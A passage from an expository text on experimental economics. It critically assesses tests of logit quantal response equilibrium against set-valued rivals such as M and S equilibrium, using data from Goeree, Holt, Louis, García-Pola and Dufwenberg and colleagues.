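In the basic game, logit QRE predicts that both players choose each action a third of the time, whatever λ is. In the fourth version, it predicts that Row chooses action 1 more than a third of the time at every positive λ. Row did choose action 1 more often, so a forecast made from the payoff table would have got the direction right.

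However, Row players responded in the wrong direction. Column's frequency of 1 rose from 32% to 49%, which made 2 the best action for Row, but Row chose 2 less often than before. The cyclic monotonicity sum for this pair of games is −0.09, and it is also negative when the fourth version is compared with either of the other two. Row players seem to have noticed their own higher payoff and paid little attention to Column's reaction, much as Friedman and Ward suspected of their subjects. Only one session played the fourth version, so some of the difference could come from the particular people in it.

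A forecast can also fail when players behave in line with QRE. Suppose an analyst assumes that λ is 0.5 in the game with the two bonuses and forecasts that Up becomes more common when t rises from 0 to 1. If λ is really 3, Up becomes less common instead. The players still pass both response tests because they respond to expected payoffs as they would under QRE.

Theorem 2 and cyclic monotonicity use payoffs calculated from observed play, so neither tests whether the model can predict that play. Schmutzler contrasts Theorem 2 on this point with his own result for supermodular games, which predicts the direction of change from properties known before the experiment.

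Haile and colleagues also propose a test that removes actions instead of changing payoffs. Each remaining action should be at least as likely as before. This prediction requires only that the disturbances on the remaining actions keep the same distribution, so the noise may depend on payoffs. But opponents may react to the missing actions. The experimenter can avoid this by removing actions only from the player who moves first in a two-stage game, because the second player then faces the same choice after any given first move. With three actions for the first player, the full game and the three games with two actions each give nine inequalities to check.

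### Goeree and Holt's data again

Goeree and Holt's matching pennies experiment shows what these tests can and cannot establish. Column plays Left with probability p, Row plays Up with probability q, and Row's payoff at (Up, Left) is θ. Up's expected advantage over Down is θp − 40, and Left's expected advantage over Right is 40 − 80q. The table uses the observed frequencies for p and q. The implied λ is the log-odds of choosing an action divided by that action's payoff advantage, which for Up is ln[q/(1 − q)]/(θp − 40).

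| θ | Up's advantage | Up chosen | Row's implied λ | Left's advantage | Left chosen | Column's implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | −4.8 | 8% | 0.51 | 33.6 | 80% | 0.041 |
| 80 | −1.6 | 48% | 0.05 | 1.6 | 48% | −0.05 |
| 320 | 11.2 | 96% | 0.28 | −36.8 | 16% | 0.045 |

Both players pass the ordering test, because each chooses an action more often when its advantage is larger. The middle row provides no useful information about λ, since both players were close to indifferent and split their choices almost evenly. In the outer treatments, Row's implied λ is roughly 6 to 12 times Column's, so a model with a common λ badly mispredicts the size of the responses.

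The ordering test is fragile because there were only about 25 people in each role. In the 320 treatment, 16% would be four people choosing Left. If one of them had chosen Right instead, Up's advantage would have been −1.6 rather than 11.2. That is the same payoff advantage as in the symmetric game, but the frequency of Up was very different, so the data would have failed the test. A large prize magnifies the effect of sampling error in the opponent's choices on Row's payoff advantage. The change in Row's choices, from 8% to 96%, is far too large to be chance, so the evidence on direction is much stronger than the evidence from the ordering test.

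Sampling error also can't fully explain the failure of a common λ. With Column's λ of about 0.04, a disadvantage of 4.8 should lead Row to play Up about 45% of the time, or 11 people out of 25, whereas the observed 8% would be two people. Different values of λ for the two roles would fit better, but roles were assigned randomly, so there is no obvious reason why Row players should be so much more precise. It is more plausible that Row players misjudged how Column would behave, since they played only once.

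### A price floor that lowered profits

Dufwenberg, Gneezy and colleagues (2002) reported an experiment that counts against logit QRE. Sellers competed on price, as in the Bertrand model, and the experimenters varied the price floor. In Nash equilibrium sellers charge the minimum or close to it, so a higher floor should raise their profits. The higher floor lowered joint profits with two sellers, but not with four.

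Logit QRE with a fixed λ makes the same prediction as Nash equilibrium here. Take the earlier Bertrand model with two sellers and continuous prices. Let P(u) be the price that exceeds a fraction u of all prices, and let g(u) be the density of prices there. The method used for the traveller's dilemma gives

g′(u) = λ[1 − u − P(u)g(u)].

The curve P(u) starts higher with a high floor than with a low one, and both curves end at the maximum price. If the high-floor curve fell below the other somewhere in between, it would have a higher density at the crossing, because P(u) rises more slowly where prices are denser. Under the equation, its density would then stay higher for as long as its prices were lower, so it could never reach the maximum. The high floor must therefore raise every percentile of prices, at every λ. It also raises the lower of the two prices, and with it the sellers' joint profit.

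The Luce rule also predicts a rise. With α = 0.5 and prices up to 100, a floor of 10 raises the average winning price from 31.6 to 35.1.

Dufwenberg and colleagues found that logit fit some features of their data but not all. Haile and colleagues quote them as finding a feature "impossible to reconcile with" QRE. Taken literally, that claim conflicts with Theorem 1, and it also depends on holding the noise fixed between treatments. If α in the Luce example rises from 0.5 to 0.7 when the floor goes up, the average winning price falls from 31.6 to 30.4. A defender of QRE could argue that the floor made people more careful, but would need evidence other than the prices.

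Dufwenberg and colleagues' own explanation is based on how "threatening" the equilibrium is. Without a floor, sellers earn almost nothing in equilibrium, so they lose almost nothing by naming a higher price. With a floor, a seller who does so gives up a real profit. Logit QRE already includes this incentive, since its players make costly mistakes less often. But the argument about P(u) shows that at a fixed λ the incentive never outweighs the direct effect of excluding low prices.

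### Setting up a test in advance

A convincing test starts with a written prediction. The experimenter chooses the response function before seeing any data, because the choice can determine the predicted direction. Given Bayer and colleagues' result on the number of sellers, for example, a researcher who waited for the data could pick logit if average posted prices rose and the Luce rule if they fell.

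The experimenter also fixes λ, or a range for it, using a different game with similar stakes and subjects, as Goeree and Holt did in their effort experiments. The experimenter then writes down the action, the predicted direction and the rounds that count. If the model has several equilibria in the chosen range of λ, the experimenter also specifies which one the prediction refers to. If the predicted direction changes within that range, the model doesn't predict a direction, and the experimenter should change the payoffs or find a better estimate of λ.

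The games should include some for which rival theories make different predictions, which is rarely the case in supermodular games. Raising X from 4 to 9 in matching pennies is a good choice because logit's prediction differs from those of both Nash equilibrium and the ε-perfect model. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise of 12 percentage points that logit predicts at λ = 1, a test needs about 220 independent choices in each treatment, and more if the same people choose repeatedly. The volunteer's dilemma is another good choice if λ is around 5, where logit and Nash equilibrium make different predictions about whether larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer.

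The response tests help explain why a forecast succeeded or failed. If the forecast fails but players pass the response tests, the assumed λ or response function is probably wrong. If the forecast succeeds but players fail the response tests, as Row players did in the card-matching games, their behavior changed in the predicted direction for a reason other than the one in the QRE model.

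## What the experiments comparing logit QRE with set-valued theories show

Two sets of experiments compare logit QRE with M and S equilibrium, and logit does badly in both. Most of the comparisons test how well each theory describes play within a single game. Only a few of the games are similar enough to provide evidence about the direction of change.

### Thirteen games with three actions

Goeree and García-Pola recruited 141 people for 16 sessions, six in a laboratory and ten online. They used thirteen games in which every player had the same three actions, R, B and Y, and the same payoff table. Ten games had two players, and the other three had three players. Each session had eight or nine people, who usually played a game for fifteen rounds and changed opponents after each round. In every round, they also stated how likely they thought an opponent was to choose each action.

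A theory that predicts a large set of outcomes will be right more often than one that predicts a small set. Goeree and García-Pola adjust for this with a measure Selten proposed in 1991, which is the hit rate (the share of observations that fall in the predicted set) minus the set's area as a share of all possible outcomes. A theory that allows every outcome scores 1 − 1 = 0. Each observation seems to be one person's choice frequencies in a game, because the hit rates for single games are all multiples of 1/8, 1/9, 1/16 or 1/18.

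| All games together | Hit rate | Area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S equilibrium, ε = 1/6 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Regular QRE | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Level-k, any mix of levels | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

(Rounding explains why the first score is not 0.53.) S equilibrium's set is a quarter of the size of regular QRE's but captures about as many people, and S equilibrium scores higher in twelve of the thirteen games.

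The comparison gives S equilibrium an advantage, because Goeree and García-Pola chose ε to suit these data and regular QRE has no parameter to adjust. The table also leaves out logit with a fixed λ, the version of QRE that economists use to predict the direction of change.

### Fitting each game and predicting new ones

Goeree and García-Pola also fitted several models to each game separately. They rejected a model if its best fit was significantly worse, at the 1% level, than the fit obtained by using the observed frequencies.

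| Model | Games in which the data reject it | Range of the fitted parameter |
|---|---|---|
| S equilibrium | 0 of 13 | ε from 0.06 to 1 |
| μ equilibrium | 4 of 13 | ε from 0.10 to 1 |
| ε-perfect | 5 of 13 | ε from 0.03 to 0.37 |
| Level-k | 7 of 13 | average level from 0 to 2.4 |
| Logit QRE | 9 of 13 | λ from 0 to 1.0 |

S equilibrium passes easily because any average inside its set counts as a perfect fit. The ε-perfect model is a fairer comparison for logit, since both have one parameter and predict particular frequencies. It still does better than logit, although the exact number of rejections depends on which games the experimenters chose. Goeree and García-Pola use four of the thirteen games to illustrate or test specific weaknesses of QRE. Without those four, the tests reject logit in five of the remaining nine games and the ε-perfect model in three. The tests also treat all the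 choices in a game as independent, although at most 18 people made them, so the tests probably reject every model too often.

The fitted ε depends on the fitting method as well as the game. For game g3, maximising Selten's measure gives a value of 0.07, while maximising the likelihood gives 1. Goeree and García-Pola interpret the high value as a sign that the best action in that game is hard to identify, but the low value would suggest that it is easy to identify.

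To test predictions for new games, they fitted each model to many subsets of the thirteen games and predicted play in the rest. The ε-perfect model predicted better than logit in 97% of the 16,368 comparisons. They all reuse the same thirteen games, so the 97% is much weaker evidence than it would be if the comparisons were independent. Part of the advantage may come from payoff units, because λ depends on the scale of the payoffs and ε does not.

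### Games in which QRE cannot match the data

In the game called g2, 88% of choices were B. The table shows a player's payoffs against each action of the opponent.

| | R | B | Y | Chosen | Average stated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 100 | 80 | 10 | 6% | 25% |
| B | 100 | 100 | 20 | 88% | 52% |
| Y | 80 | 100 | 40 | 6% | 23% |

The game is symmetric, so suppose both players choose R, B and Y with the same probabilities r, b and y. B earns 20b + 10y more than R, which is always positive, so b is greater than r in every regular QRE. Y earns 20(b − r) + 30y more than R, so y is also greater than r. Y earns 20(y − r) more than B, and this is positive because y is greater than r, so y is greater than b. Y is therefore the most common action in every regular QRE, and B has a probability below 50%.

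People lost little by choosing B. They chose R and Y equally often, and in that case B and Y earn the same on average. This tie also lets the ε-perfect model match the data. The model gives R and Y the same minimum probability, so B is as good as Y and can receive all the remaining probability. At ε = 0.066, B's share is 88%.

Goeree and García-Pola attribute QRE's failure to its assumption that beliefs are correct, but wrong beliefs alone cannot explain why B was so popular. The average stated belief makes B the best action by only 0.4 tokens, or about a quarter of an Australian cent. Only 54% of choices in this game were best replies to the beliefs stated with them, which means many people must have chosen B when Y was slightly better given their own beliefs.

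In another game, g7, R and B are identical, so QRE requires equal shares. People chose R 65% of the time, B 29% and Y 6%. The unequal shares of R and B are only weak evidence against QRE, because the 120 choices came from just eight people. If each person picked one of the two identical actions at random and stuck to it, the split would be six to two or more uneven 29% of the time. The low share of Y is stronger evidence, because any QRE of this game makes Y at least as common as either of the identical actions. Logit fits best at λ = 0, where each action has a share of one third.

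Goeree and Louis ran sessions of 16 people, who played games with two actions for 8 rounds and games with three actions for 15. Nobody met the same opponent twice in the same game, and people again stated their beliefs in every round. Goeree and Louis designed one game to have a large region of outcomes that logit QRE in particular cannot produce. A player's payoffs in this game were as follows.

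| | R | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| B | 500 | 40 | 0 |
| Y | 50 | 61 | 30 |

If R and Y are equally common, Y earns slightly more than R. They therefore cannot be equally common in a logit QRE with positive λ, and R is always less common than Y along the path from random play to the Nash equilibrium, where everyone chooses Y. But when Goeree and Louis grouped the data by stated beliefs, 62% of choices fell in the region where B is the most common action and Y the least.

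The boundary of that region depends on a one-point difference in payoffs against B, where Y earns 61 and R earns 60. If Y earned 59, the logit path would start inside the region. At the best-fitting λ, logit predicts 51% for B and just under 25% each for R and Y, almost exactly on the boundary. So logit's inability to enter the region matters less than its prediction that R and Y are almost equally common.

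A similar game in the 2018 working paper by Goeree and Louis does not depend on such a small margin. Against the opponent's three actions, R's payoffs are 6, 2 and 2, B's are 20, 0 and 0, and Y's are 0, 5 and 5. An equal mix of B and Y is better than R against every action. Because the exponential function is convex, exp(λπ_B) + exp(λπ_Y) is at least 2exp(λ(π_B + π_Y)/2). A logit player therefore chooses R at most a third of the time, whatever λ and the player's beliefs are. M equilibrium allows R a higher share, for example 35% with B at 45% and Y at 20%.

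Goeree and Louis also fitted logit and μ equilibrium to each of four three-action games and used each estimate to predict the other three. Logit predicted better than an even three-way split in 4 of the 12 cases, and μ equilibrium did so in 11. But when there were several μ equilibria, Goeree and Louis matched each person to the closest one, which could not help logit because it had only one equilibrium.

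### Pairs of similar games

These results do not show which model better predicts the direction of change. A model can fit badly and still predict the direction correctly, as logit did in Goeree and Holt's matching pennies games. Most of the games above have unrelated payoff tables, so there is no direction of change to predict from one game to the next.

Goeree and García-Pola included two pairs of games in which level-k predicts no change. The share of B rose from 15% to 89% in the two-player pair and from 50% to 66% in the three-player pair, which counts against level-k. In the three-player pair, stated beliefs did not differ significantly, which is a problem for QRE because it requires beliefs to move with choices. The changes in choices do not test a logit forecast, because Goeree and García-Pola fitted λ separately to each game and got very different values (0.29 and 0.05 in the first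 pair, 1.0 and 0.035 in the second).

Goeree and Louis ran five matching pennies games in which they found changes that logit does not predict. These games are closer to a real test of comparative statics. The payoffs in the first game were as follows.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 20, 10 | 10, 60 |
| Down | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

The second game adds 40 to Row's payoffs when Column plays Left. Each later game keeps the earlier changes and adds one more. The third adds 40 to Column's payoffs when Row plays Up, the fourth adds 40 to Column's payoffs when Row plays Down, and the fifth adds 40 to Row's payoffs when Column plays Right. Every payoff in the fifth game is therefore 40 higher than in the first. None of these steps changes the payoff difference between a player's own two actions, so logit QRE with a fixed λ predicts no change in play.

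Goeree and Louis report that choices differed significantly at the 5% level in seven of the ten pairs of games, and beliefs in eight. They treat this as evidence against QRE in general, but it is not evidence against every version. The Luce rule with α = 1, for example, predicts that Left rises from 33% to 42% between the first game and the fifth, and that Up rises from 44% to 49%. Observed choices in those two games did not differ significantly (p = 0.09), so this pair gives no clear evidence against logit.

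People may also have cared about their opponent's payoff. By playing Left, Column gives Row 40 more in the second game than in the first. If both players put a fixed weight on the other's payoff, logit QRE predicts the same behaviour within two pairs of games, 1 and 5 and 2 and 4, but not within any other pair. These are the only two pairs in which stated beliefs did not differ significantly. Choices fit this pattern less well, because they differed between games 2 and 4 (p = 0.0004).

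Concern for others could also explain the results from a pair of three-action games. Between the two games, Goeree and Louis changed a player's payoffs by −5, −25 or +170, depending on whether the opponent chose R, B or Y. Logit again predicts no change in choices. In the first game people chose B most and Y least, while in the second their choices were so spread out that the best logit fit was λ = 0. Choosing Y in the second game gives the opponent 170 more than in the first, which makes Y more attractive to anyone who puts some weight on the opponent's payoff. When Goeree and Louis recalculated M equilibrium with such preferences, it matched the groups of beliefs and choices almost perfectly in both games.

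If this explanation is right, changing one player's payoff can also affect the other player's choice directly, an effect omitted from forecasts that count only each player's own money. Raising X in matching pennies would give a Column player who cares about Row some reason to play Left more often, which works against the predicted fall in Left.

### Who ran the tests

Goeree and his coauthors, who proposed M and S equilibrium, designed these experiments, chose the games and decided how to score the theories. Goeree also helped to develop regular QRE and ran many of the experiments that support logit, so he is not an outside critic of QRE. But people without a stake in any of the theories might have chosen different games.

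In a master's dissertation, *To QRE or not to QRE?*, Smith (2025) observes that researchers have done little to compare M equilibrium with QRE outside the paper that introduced M equilibrium. Smith's own comparison is theoretical and adds no new experiments. The M equilibrium paper appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2021. In May 2026, the online catalogue RePEc listed the S equilibrium paper by Goeree and García-Pola only as a working paper from 2023.

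An independent test could also include some sessions without questions about beliefs, to check whether the questions changed behaviour here as they seem to have done in Friedman and Ward's experiment.
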